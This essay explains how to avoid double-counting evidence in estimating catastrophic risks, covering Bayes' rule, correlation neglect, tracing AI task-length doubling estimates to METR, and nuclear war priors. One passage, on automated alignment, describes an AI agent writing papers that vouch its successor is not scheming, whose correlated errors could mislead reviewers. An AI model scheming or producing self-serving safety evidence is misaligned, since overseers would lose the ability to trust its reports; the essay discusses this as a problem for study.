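# Avoiding double-counting of evidence when estimating the probability of catastrophe

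## What double-counting is and why catastrophic risks invite it

Double-counting evidence means letting one observation or argument change a probability estimate more than once. The best-known example is in section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Wittgenstein was writing about memory. He describes a traveller who checks his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable, and objects that the mental image can't confirm the memory unless the image itself can be tested.

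*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder case to the newspaper buyer example. Suppose the man buys two different newspapers that both based the story on the same wire-service report. He learns a little more than he would from one paper, since a second editor thought the story fit to print, but less than he would from two papers that had each done their own reporting. Most real cases of double-counting involve partly overlapping sources like these, rather than the same source counted twice.

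Double-counting matters to anyone who has to estimate the probability of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI, or to judge someone else's estimate.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's probability for a claim, from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Odds are easier to use than probabilities when combining evidence. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1:4, and 2% to odds of 1:49.

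The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the claim after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The prior is the credence before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

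Orloff and Bloom (2022) give an example in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, that starts from a very low prior, as estimates of catastrophe often do. Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects about 1 person in 15,000. In their illustrative figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have certain eye problems, compared with 7% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 10. 90% of people with the syndrome can wrap a hand around the other wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail, compared with 10% of the population, a ratio of 9. Having both signs multiplies the prior odds by 90, but the probability that the person has the syndrome is still only about 0.6%.

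Multiplying 10 by 9 is legitimate only if the two signs are conditionally independent. Among people with the syndrome, having the eye problems must make the wrist sign neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold among people without it. The signs don't have to be independent in the population as a whole. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with a drawer of five dice, which have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks one at random and rolls it twice, getting a 7 and then an 11. For any given die, the first roll has no effect on the second. But for an observer who doesn't know which die was picked, the 7 rules out the two smallest dice and so makes an 11 more likely. The rolls are correlated because both give information about the same die, and it is correct to count both as evidence of which die it is.

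*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on how trust passes through networks, defines double-counting as combining two opinions that rest on dependent evidence. It calls two observations independent if one doesn't change the probability of the other. The definition is useful because it concerns the evidence behind the opinions, but its test for independence is too strict unless we first assume that the claim is true or that it is false. Two honest witnesses to a real event will tend to agree, and their agreement alone is no reason to discount either of them.

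### Why Bayes' rule does not double-count

When conditional independence fails, Bayes' rule still works. It just needs the right second factor. For a claim $H$ and two pieces of evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$, the combined likelihood ratio is always

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H, E_1)}$$

The second fraction measures what $E_2$ adds for someone who already has $E_1$. Under conditional independence, it equals the likelihood ratio of $E_2$ alone. If $E_2$ is a perfect copy of $E_1$, its probability given $E_1$ is 1 whether or not $H$ is true. The fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change no matter how many times someone conditions on the same evidence.

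Double-counting is a mistake in applying the rule. A person fails to recognise that the second item of evidence repeats the first, and multiplies by its full ratio when the correct factor was 1. The philosopher Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, points out that if apparently new evidence is really old evidence in disguise, a jury's probability should stay the same, but the jury may have no way to tell. He imagines a murder trial in which nobody in court knows that Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are one man. A single fact, put to that jury once under each name, would look like two. Williamson doubts that any way of sorting evidence could make such identities perfectly transparent to the people using it, so good intentions and correct formulas won't be enough to prevent double-counting.

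Here is what the mistake costs. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years at 2%. She then reads a credible leaked memo about a fault in one country's missile-warning system, and judges the memo four times as probable if such a war is coming as if it is not. (The numbers are invented.)

| Times she counts the memo | Odds of war | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:49 | 2% |
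| 1 | 4:49 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 16:49 | 25% |
| 3 | 64:49 | 57% |

Counting the memo once is correct, but counting it three times leads her to think war is more likely than not. Counting reassuring evidence repeatedly makes her estimate too low. An item with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should lower it from 2% to about 0.5%, but counting that item three times lowers it to roughly 1 in 3,000.

### How the error gets in

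The most obvious way to double-count evidence is to rely on reports that share a source, as when the analyst reads three articles about the fault that all derive from the same memo. Treating such reports as independent is called correlation neglect, and people do it readily even when they know how the reports arose. Among researchers who work from documents and interviews, the usual forms are several observations from one interview, one event that appears in different sources, and documents that quote one another, according to *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026). Evidence can also share a method. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on how generative AI produces false positives in science, argues that a gallery of positive cases from the same generator and the same analysis should count as fewer cases than it contains.

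Alternatively, the analyst's 2% prior may already reflect the memo. She may have taken the figure from a report whose writers had seen the memo, or settled on it herself after a week of reading the news. If so, she should stay at 2% when she reads the memo.

Someone's opinion reflects evidence without showing what that evidence is. If a colleague tells her that he puts the chance of war at 10%, that should change her estimate if he has seen things she hasn't, but not if he started from the same 2% and read the same memo. Counting shared evidence twice can push a credence either way, as Pruss (2012) shows in *Consolidating evidence* with a coin biased 3:1 towards either heads or tails. One observer has seen seven heads and four tails, and another has seen two heads and four tails. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so from even odds the first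 observer reaches 27:1 and the second reaches 1:9. Multiplying these odds gives 3:1. But if both observers saw the same four tails and different heads, their combined record is nine heads and four tails, and the correct odds are 243:1. The first observer should therefore become more confident after meeting someone who disagrees with her. Pruss concludes that people should remember the evidence behind a credence as well as the credence itself, since nobody could tell from the odds 27:1 and 1:9 that the tails were shared.

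The analyst can double-count evidence just by hearing it repeatedly, even when no second person's opinion is involved. Suppose she hears about the same fault again at a conference and then on a podcast. She has learned nothing new, but the claim has become familiar, and she may easily mistake that familiarity for support.

Rehearsal happens inside one head. A friend points out that the two governments have just reopened a hotline. The analyst replies by going back over the memo, and comes away as worried as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *One Argument Against An Army* describes this habit. The supporting arguments had already done their work when the objection arrived, so the credence has to come down, even if it stays fairly high. Yudkowsky thinks it worse to double-count only the favourable evidence than to double-count everything, and a simple case bears him out. Let the memo have a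 ratio of 4 and the hotline a ratio of 1/4. They cancel. Count both twice and they still cancel, at 16 times 1/16. Count only the memo twice and a spurious factor of 4 is left over. (Doubling everything is hardly safe either. It exaggerates whichever way the balance happens to lean.)

The last route is the hardest for analysts to notice in their own reasoning. Suppose a radar station sends an ambiguous report. An analyst who already thinks war is fairly likely interprets it as a hostile test, then treats that test as evidence and raises her credence in war. Her earlier belief is counted twice, once as the prior and again in the likelihood ratio she assigns to the report.

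### The opposite error

Someone wary of double-counting can discard too much evidence. Two reports that share a source may still add different information, and discarding the second as a duplicate loses what only that report adds.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated worlds in which a source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, each correct 65% of the time. They varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated. When the errors were independent, three agreeing reports from one source counted as much as three independent reports. At two intermediate levels of dependence, they were equivalent to 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports. They were equivalent to a single report only when they were exact copies. Keeping one report per source is therefore right for exact copies but discards evidence in the other cases. At the milder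 intermediate level, this rule gave results further from the correct answer, on average, than counting every report in full.

The analyst can also make the mistake of discarding new evidence as a repeat. Suppose the second article about the warning system mentions the memo, but its reporter also found an engineer who had discovered the fault on his own. If the engineer's account is conditionally independent of the memo and also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct credence is 25%, but an analyst who dismisses the article as a repeat stays at 7.5%. If the article only copies the memo, 7.5% is correct, and an analyst who counts it as independent evidence wrongly arrives at 25%. She can't work out from the arithmetic which case applies, so she has to find out where the article's information came from.

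### Why catastrophes make it worse

A weather forecaster who double-counts evidence can be found out within a season, when it rains on only 70% of the days she gave a 90% chance of rain. Nobody has such a record for the end of civilisation. Suppose one analyst counts the memo once and estimates a 7.5% chance of nuclear war per decade, while another counts it twice and estimates 25%. A decade without nuclear war would favour the first analyst by a factor of only 1.2, because she gave that outcome a probability of about 92% and the second gave it about 75%. If the risk never changed, it would take close to 150 years without a nuclear war to favour her by 20 to 1. If nobody survives a catastrophe, the people who underestimated its probability will never see their forecasts checked against the outcome.

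Some probability estimates can never be checked against an outcome. Shiller and colleagues use 206 observable indicators to estimate the probability that various AI systems and animals are conscious, but nobody can directly check whether a system or animal is conscious. Their model treats related indicators as conditionally independent. They call this assumption unrealistic and say it risks double-counting, though they expect some protection because overlapping indicators affect the result through a shared intermediate step. That step probably does help, but no future observation will show how much.

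Original data are also scarce. Only two cities have suffered nuclear attack, and few near misses are known. Many people write about these events, so there are many books, articles and talks about each one. A reader who judges the amount of evidence by the number of texts will think she has far more than exists.

The people who write those texts also read one another. In a small field, someone who publishes one estimate has often reviewed the next or taught the person who wrote it, so agreement among them may reflect one argument that persuaded everybody. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what amounts to the extreme case, a field with a single author. An AI agent writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming, that is, not secretly working towards its own goals. Ten such papers are very reassuring if treated as independent, but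 their uncertainties are correlated, so the errors may all go the same way. Having an agent pick out a few key papers makes the correlations easier to handle, but requires trusting that agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Finally, double-counting distorts low probabilities more, in proportion, than high ones. A small probability is almost equal to the odds, so a factor that multiplies the odds multiplies the probability by nearly as much. If the starting probability is 50%, counting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 twice gives 94% instead of 80%, which would change few decisions. If it is 0.1%, the same mistake gives 1.6% instead of 0.4%. Anyone who sets a prevention budget in proportion to the risk would then spend four times as much as she should, and if she double-counted equally strong reassuring evidence, she would spend about a quarter of what she should. Even weak duplicates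 can add up to a large error, since five unrecognised ones with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, none striking enough to prompt a second look, are enough to raise a credence from 2% to 13%.

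## Tracing each piece of evidence to its origin

Two reports can reach the same conclusion because one copied the other or because each writer investigated separately. To find out which, an analyst has to trace where each report got its information. She also has to write down what she finds, because a credence can rest on dozens of items read over several years. Her evidence record lists each item behind a credence, its origin and the weight she gives it. The origin may be an observation, a dataset or an argument, and reports that derive from the same one have a common origin.

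Keeping such a record is tedious but worthwhile, mainly because people overlook common origins even when someone has just explained them.

### How people miss overlaps they know about

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

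One group saw those four numbers, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. A second group saw A's estimate of 12 and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer, so their screens showed 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information. The second group could work out that B's estimate was 9, for example, because 10.5 is the average of 12 and 9, so the best answer was still 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because this gives A's estimate five-eighths of the total weight instead of a quarter.

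The second group's instructions included a diagram of the overlap, and participants couldn't begin until they had answered every control question correctly, including some that required them to calculate these averages. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect of the overlap from 0 (fully corrected for it) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 in this group, compared with 0.05 in the group that saw the original estimates. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payments lowered the median only to 0.65. The effect was smaller, at 0.39, in a version that changed several details of the task, and smaller still, at 0.24, in one where participants chose when to stop reading the instructions and begin.

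Arithmetic was not the main difficulty. With only two computers and one averaged report, median neglect fell to zero, though this version was very easy because the averaged report was itself the correct answer. When participants saw four messages based on the same two computers, the median rose to 0.25, although the calculation was no harder.

Drawing attention to the overlap almost eliminated the mistake, even with all four computers. The median was 0.02 among participants who faced rounds both with and without the overlap and knew which kind each was, and 0.09 among those who received a hint to think carefully about what the averaged reports were made of. Enke and Zimmermann divide the task into noticing the overlap, realising that recovering the original estimates would undo it, and doing the sums. Most of the difficulty came in the first two steps. An analyst who keeps an evidence record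 has to deal with the overlap before she calculates anything. However, the experiment didn't test written records, and its participants knew exactly how each report had come about, which readers of the news rarely do.

Participants learned little from experience. The container in the example held 10 items, so the mistaken answer of 9.88 was closer to the truth than the correct answer of 7.75. Ignoring the overlap gives less accurate estimates over many rounds, but it can easily give a more accurate one in a single round. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a market in which participants traded on the same kind of information. These participants learned the true value after every round but still improved little, if at all.

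In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) compared a true consensus, in which several reports draw on different primary sources, with a false one, in which they all draw on the same source. Participants were equally confident in both cases, even right after saying that a true consensus is more believable. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) argued that participants may have been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. When the experimenters made that independence clear, people trusted the true consensus more. Both results give a reader reason to establish how sources are related before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

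### Building the record

Each entry should describe something that somebody observed, such as "technicians logged a false alarm during a test in March", rather than a conclusion, such as "the warning system is unreliable". One observation can support many conclusions. For example, an article about an unreliable warning system and another about a ministry hiding a defect can both rely on the same test log, which the analyst will notice when she writes down the observation behind each. An entry can also describe an argument, and it should then list the premises, because arguments with different names often share a premise.

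She then traces each entry back by checking whether the report's writer observed what he describes or read about it. The answer is often in a footnote or a description of methods. If he read about it, she goes to what he read. It is best to trace individual claims rather than whole documents, because one document may contain both new measurements and borrowed figures.

Next she draws arrows from each origin to the reports that depend on it. To test whether a report depends on an origin, she can ask whether the report would have come out differently if the origin had been different. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of dependence. Editors of ancient texts use them to work out which manuscripts descend from which, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error independently.

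Finally, she groups the reports that have a common origin and notes what each one adds. A report may add a new observation, a check on the original, a new analysis or a well-informed person's judgement, but often it adds nothing. A revised estimate replaces the earlier one, so she shouldn't include both.

Here is a short record for the analyst who read about the fault in the missile-warning system, again with invented numbers.

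| Observation | Who made it | Where she met it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians logged a fault in the warning system | The technicians, in the leaked memo | Three articles, a conference talk, a podcast | 4 |
| An engineer found the fault on his own | The engineer | The second article | 4, given the memo |
| Two governments reopened a hotline | The governments | A friend, the evening news | 1/4 |

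She found these items in seven places, but the record has three entries. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 4, which raises her estimate from 2% to 7.5%. The second article appears in two rows because it repeats the memo and adds the engineer.

### When to stop

Tracing could go on indefinitely, since the technicians' log depends on instruments that somebody else calibrated. The analyst can normally stop when she reaches the person who made the observation or the first statement of the argument. She can stop sooner if nothing she might still discover would change her estimate much. Suppose she starts from 2% and can't tell whether two reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, are independent. Her estimate will be 2.2% if she counts one and 2.4% if she counts both, so the question isn't worth an afternoon's work. If each ratio is 4, the estimates are 7.5% and 25%, and the difference is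 large enough to justify the work. It makes sense to start with the strongest evidence and to check weaker items in batches, since weak duplicates add up.

Some sources do not disclose their basis. A newspaper may cite unnamed officials, or a forecaster may publish a number without reasons. The analyst should ask what the claim is based on, since people often answer. If they don't, she can compare the report with its suspected origin. Details that the origin lacks suggest a separate source, as does publication before the origin became available. A mistake that appears in both suggests copying. If she still can't tell, she should put the report in the group it most probably belongs to, mark the arrow as uncertain and calculate her credence twice, once treating the report as independent and once as a copy. The correct answer lies between the two results.

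The analyst also can't judge the quality of an observation that is kept secret, and grouping doesn't solve this problem. Even if two newspapers spoke to different officials, both officials may have been badly informed.

### How fast AI task lengths double

The speed of AI progress matters to anyone estimating the probability of losing control over AI within the next few years. In the first half of 2026, a reader could find four organisations that appeared to agree on that speed. They measured it by how long the length of task that AI can complete takes to double, and each put that time between 3 and 4.5 months.

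The figures originally come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares the results with how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023 and about seven months for those since 2019.

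The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. AISI attributes this figure to METR's results in the main text of *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and explains in a footnote that it calculated the figure by fitting METR's data. It used 80% reliability instead of 50%, started with o1-preview and left out Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model. Including that model lowers the figure to 4 months. The calculation adds evidence of fast growth at a stricter standard of reliability, but it involves no new tests of models on software tasks.

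Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project give 4 and 4.5 months, down from their previous median of 5.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons for the change: METR's new version shows a faster trend, METR's results for new models continue it, and the two forecasters analysed the existing data points further. All three go back to METR's measurements. The update attributes the half-month gap between the forecasters to Kokotajlo giving a little less weight than Lifland to a partial return to the older, slower trend, so the gap doesn't reflect different data either.

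The same update also predicts when AI will automate coding, using other evidence, including the revenue of Anthropic's coding product and the expectations of researchers at AI companies. The revenue has a separate origin, but the researchers' expectations are harder to trace because they may be based on what the researchers see at work, on METR's chart, or on both.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling "roughly every four months". It cites METR's measure in a footnote but shows no calculation. It gives three examples from its own Claude models: tasks of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Going from an hour and a half to 12 hours takes three doublings, or one every four months over a year. The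 figure may come from this calculation, but the match could also be a coincidence, because the first and last examples imply a doubling time of only 3.2 months. In METR's January table, Sonnet 3.7 has a horizon of 60 minutes, not 90, which would shorten the second year's doubling time to about 3.3 months. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so the record should list its figure as derived from METR's series by an unknown calculation.

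Other outlets made the origin of these figures harder to see when they repeated them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* credits METR with the 4.2 months that AISI had calculated. A reader who had already seen METR's 89 days might take this for a second finding by METR. *Anthropic*, an article by gentic news, attributes the four-month figure to Anthropic's "internal metrics", which makes an outside measurement look like independent evidence from inside a laboratory.

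The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* says that METR's January update "confirms" the faster trend since 2024, which METR had earlier suggested from very few models. This confirmation is partly new evidence, because METR added 73 tasks. But the other 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set, 53 of them with revisions, and METR points out the substantial overlap. The January figure should therefore replace METR's earlier one in the record.

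| Statement | Origin of the measurements | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| METR: 89 days | METR's tests | The measurements and a fitted trend |
| AISI: 4.2 months, software | METR's tests | A fit at 80% reliability |
| AI Futures Project: 4 and 4.5 months | METR's tests | Two forecasters' judgement of the current pace |
| Anthropic: roughly four months | METR's tests | No new measurement; calculation unknown |
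| Help Net Security: 4.2 months | METR's tests, through AISI | Nothing |
| gentic news: four months | METR's tests, through Anthropic | Nothing |
| AISI: 4.7 months, cybersecurity | AISI's own tests | New measurements on different tasks |

### One correction for the whole group

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model, which shows why these figures belong together. METR estimates a model's probability of success on a task that takes people time $t$ with the curve

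$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less.

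Before METR's correction, the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, by akimakimov, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours. It calculated a "local doubling time" of 49 days from the jump between GPT-5.2 and that model, and predicted that AI would reach a "superhuman coder" milestone in July 2026. The correction, which required no new test of the model, undermined this calculation by lowering the Opus 4.6 value about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

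Every figure based on METR's measurements inherited the same problem, whoever published it. Figures calculated before 3 March went out of date together, and later ones could use the corrected values. Anthropic's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 matches the corrected value. AISI probably used corrected data too, because one of its fits includes Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May according to the log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI Futures Project says it used version 1.1 but doesn't specify whether the values were from before or after the correction.

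The effect on the doubling time was probably small. METR gives no corrected doubling time, but a rough calculation puts it at around 93 days, up from 89. Two years of growth at one doubling every 89 days is about eight doublings, and lowering the final horizon by 20% while leaving the first unchanged removes about a third of one doubling. AISI's figure would move in the same direction, because the mistake had lowered the 80% horizons of earlier models the most and so exaggerated growth in the 80% horizon too.

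Estimates that rely on METR's measurements also inherit larger uncertainties. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks in AI research engineering. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) warns, in the words of one of the method's main authors, that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Agreement among METR, AISI, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic does not reduce these uncertainties.

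Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. If that is right, all four METR-based figures deserve less weight. A reader who had treated them as separate findings might think the criticism weakened only one.

### Evidence with a partly separate origin

AISI's cybersecurity figure belongs in a different group. AISI gave models its own tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and timed human experts on over a third of them. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did considerably better than either trend predicted. The mistake METR corrected in March didn't affect these results, and the objection about METR's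 peers doesn't directly apply to them. But AISI also has few long tasks, with only six that take experts eight hours or more.

AISI's and METR's results aren't completely independent. AISI tests many of the same models as METR, and METR's tasks include some cybersecurity. Both organisations measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so if that is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI, both trends could be misleading in the same way. METR also moved its tests in January to Inspect, a framework that AISI developed. The shared software probably matters little, because METR ran several models on both its old and new systems and found mostly small differences. AISI's cybersecurity figure therefore deserves more weight than another retelling of METR's result, but less than a completely independent study.

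The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, also has a partly separate origin. It combines scores from many benchmarks, so errors in METR's task timings wouldn't invalidate it. But it measures many of the same models, and its points don't convert directly into hours of human work. It can support the claim that AI is progressing faster without supporting a doubling time of four months.

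*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one researcher's reasons for changing his mind about AI progress. He cites doubling times of about 3.5 months for 2025, which come from METR's series and so belong in the METR group. He also cites evidence that doesn't come from a benchmark, namely demonstrations he had seen of AI systems completing easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years. The demonstrations get their own entry, with him as the observer. The next step in tracing them would be to find out who chose them and how many failed attempts he wasn't shown.

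## Keeping the starting probability apart from the evidence

The analyst's prior of 2% may already reflect the leaked memo or other items on her evidence record. Before she updates this prior, she should write down which evidence it already reflects.

The estimator needs only a few lines to describe her prior, giving the event and period it covers, the method behind it, the data that went into it and the date of the newest data. She can then take each piece of evidence she has recorded and ask whether the prior would have been different without it. If so, she can leave that evidence out, or go back to a prior that predates it and multiply by its likelihood ratio once. Going back is easy when the prior comes from a formula but hard when it comes from a general impression, because people can't easily tell what they would have thought without evidence they have known for years. Philosophers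 discuss a version of this as the problem of old evidence.

### A prior made of peaceful years

The simplest prior for nuclear war comes from counting the years without one. Between August 1945 and August 2026 there were 81. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns that count into a probability. It assumes that the chance of war, $p$, is the same every year, and that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any data came in. The probability of $n$ peaceful years is $(1-p)^n$, so after seeing them the average value of $p$ is

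$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This gives 50% with $n = 0$ and 1/83, or about 1.2% a year, with $n = 81$. The peaceful years account for the whole drop.

Someone who starts from 1.2% and then argues for a lower figure because deterrence has worked for eighty years is counting those years twice. Putting them through the formula twice, as if there had been 162, lowers the annual chance of a war from 1.2% to 0.6% and the ten-year chance from 11% to 6%. The double-counting is easy to miss when the wording changes, as in "leaders have always stepped back from the brink" or "the taboo on using these weapons has held".

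The opposite mistake is to assume that 1.2% covers everything known about the period. It reflects only whether war occurred in each of 81 years, so the year of the Cuban missile crisis counts the same as a quiet year in the 1990s. The prior includes the crisis's peaceful end but not how close it came to war. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, use asteroids to show why near misses are useful evidence. If asteroids of some size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of records will probably contain no impact, but it may contain several close passes that reveal the danger. To update her prior on the missile crisis, the analyst should estimate how much more probable such a close call is if the yearly risk is high than if it is low, given that the year ended without war.

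### A prior made of false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) provide a more detailed prior in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it mistakenly believed the other had attacked. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure.

In the American system, a signal from one kind of sensor leads to a first-level conference of officers, and confirmation from a second kind leads to a second-level conference. If the warning still looks real, a third conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983, there were 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year and either none or two second-level ones. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Soviet and Russian systems behaved similarly and that the rates hadn't changed much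 since. They estimated a mean probability of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

An analyst who adopts their 2% has already counted the false alarms of those years. Two of the best known are the training tape that imitated a Soviet attack in November 1979 and the faulty computer chip of June 1980. If she reads an account of each and multiplies the odds by 1.5 both times (an invented weight), her estimate rises to 4.4%, more than double, because she has counted the same alarms twice.

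The leaked memo about the warning system is also weaker evidence when the prior is based on dozens or hundreds of alarms a year. Such a prior already includes faults like the one in the memo, so one more logged fault should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless it is of an unusually dangerous kind. A ratio of 4 might be appropriate if the prior had left these faults out.

The 2% also already includes reassuring evidence. In 1995, Russian leaders considered a nuclear response when a Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile fired from a submarine, but they decided against it. Barrett and colleagues treat this as one trial with no launch. By the same formula as before, this lowers the average probability that leaders would launch on such a warning in calm times from 1/2 to 1/3. Lowering the 2% because Russia didn't launch in 1995 would therefore count the incident twice.

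Later data would need different handling. The American command that runs the system stopped publishing its alarm rates in the mid-1980s. If a recent count leaked, she should replace the old rate in the model with it and run the model again. Multiplying the final 2% by a factor for "fewer alarms" would give the wrong answer, because the model counts each past alarm both as an opportunity for war and as a case where the warning went no further. Halving the alarm rate therefore cuts the estimated risk by less than half.

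Barrett and colleagues compare their median with an earlier estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. The figures are close, but the model's most likely rate of US-Russian crises, one in fifty years, also comes from Hellman, who based it on the Cuban missile crisis. Crises account for about half of the modelled risk. The two estimates therefore agree partly because they share this input, although most of the model's other inputs come from other sources.

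### Fitting and testing a model on the same data

Barrett and colleagues also checked their result against the absence of nuclear war from 1975 to 2012. A model with a mean above 8% a year would be inconsistent with those 37 years at the usual 95% level, and theirs passes. But they had already used the decision not to launch in 1995 to set one of the model's inputs, so they used part of the same evidence both to build the model and to test it.

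Many climate scientists would object to this. They tune uncertain quantities in their models until the output matches past temperatures, and a common view among them is that the match then can't count in the model's favour. Only data that played no part in the tuning can do that. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that Bayesian reasoning imposes no such rule. A general model $M$ is a family of specific versions $M_1, M_2, \ldots$, each with its own settings. The probability it gives to the data $E$ is an average over the versions:

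$$P(E \mid M) = \sum_i P(E \mid M_i)\,P(M_i \mid M)$$

The data need to be used only once to compare both the settings within a family and the families themselves. Comparing the terms of the sum shows which settings fit best, and comparing the totals for two families shows which family the data support more.

Suppose one theory puts the risk of nuclear war at exactly 1% every year. Under a rival theory, the risk is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. The probability of 81 peaceful years is 44% under the first theory but only 1/82 under the second, because most of the values the second allows make war likely much sooner. The peaceful record therefore favours the first theory by 36 to 1. Someone who holds the second theory can use the same calculation to work out which values remain plausible.

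Now suppose he first fits his theory to the 81 years, then calculates how probable the fitted version makes those same years. He gets 50%, slightly better than the first theory's 44%. The deficit of 36 to 1 has disappeared only because he replaced the probabilities $P(M_i \mid M)$ he had before using the data with those he had afterward. This is real double-counting, and Steele and Werndl reject it as firmly as the climate scientists do. They compare it to a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some hair found at the scene, then cites the earring and hair as further evidence against her.

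They also describe a legitimate case of using the same evidence twice, from climate science. Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures to estimate how much airborne particles cool the planet, and all the versions that best matched those temperatures included natural influences. The same temperature record therefore determined the cooling estimate and supported the models with both influences over those with only human ones.

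A good fit doesn't always favour a family, however. The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to fix a theory's settings support that particular version but don't change the support for the general theory. This is correct when the rival families can match the data equally well with equally plausible settings. Steele and Werndl find this in two climate models by Knutti and colleagues, where the data narrowed the range of particle cooling in the same way for both models and favoured neither.

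The demand for new data also makes sense when nobody can write down the probabilities that the formula needs. A modeller who tries forty structures and publishes only the one that worked has used the data to choose that structure, and readers can't average over the thirty-nine they never see. Predicting something the modeller hadn't seen avoids this problem. In a later paper, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, Steele and Werndl accept that cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest, supports part of the demand for new data.

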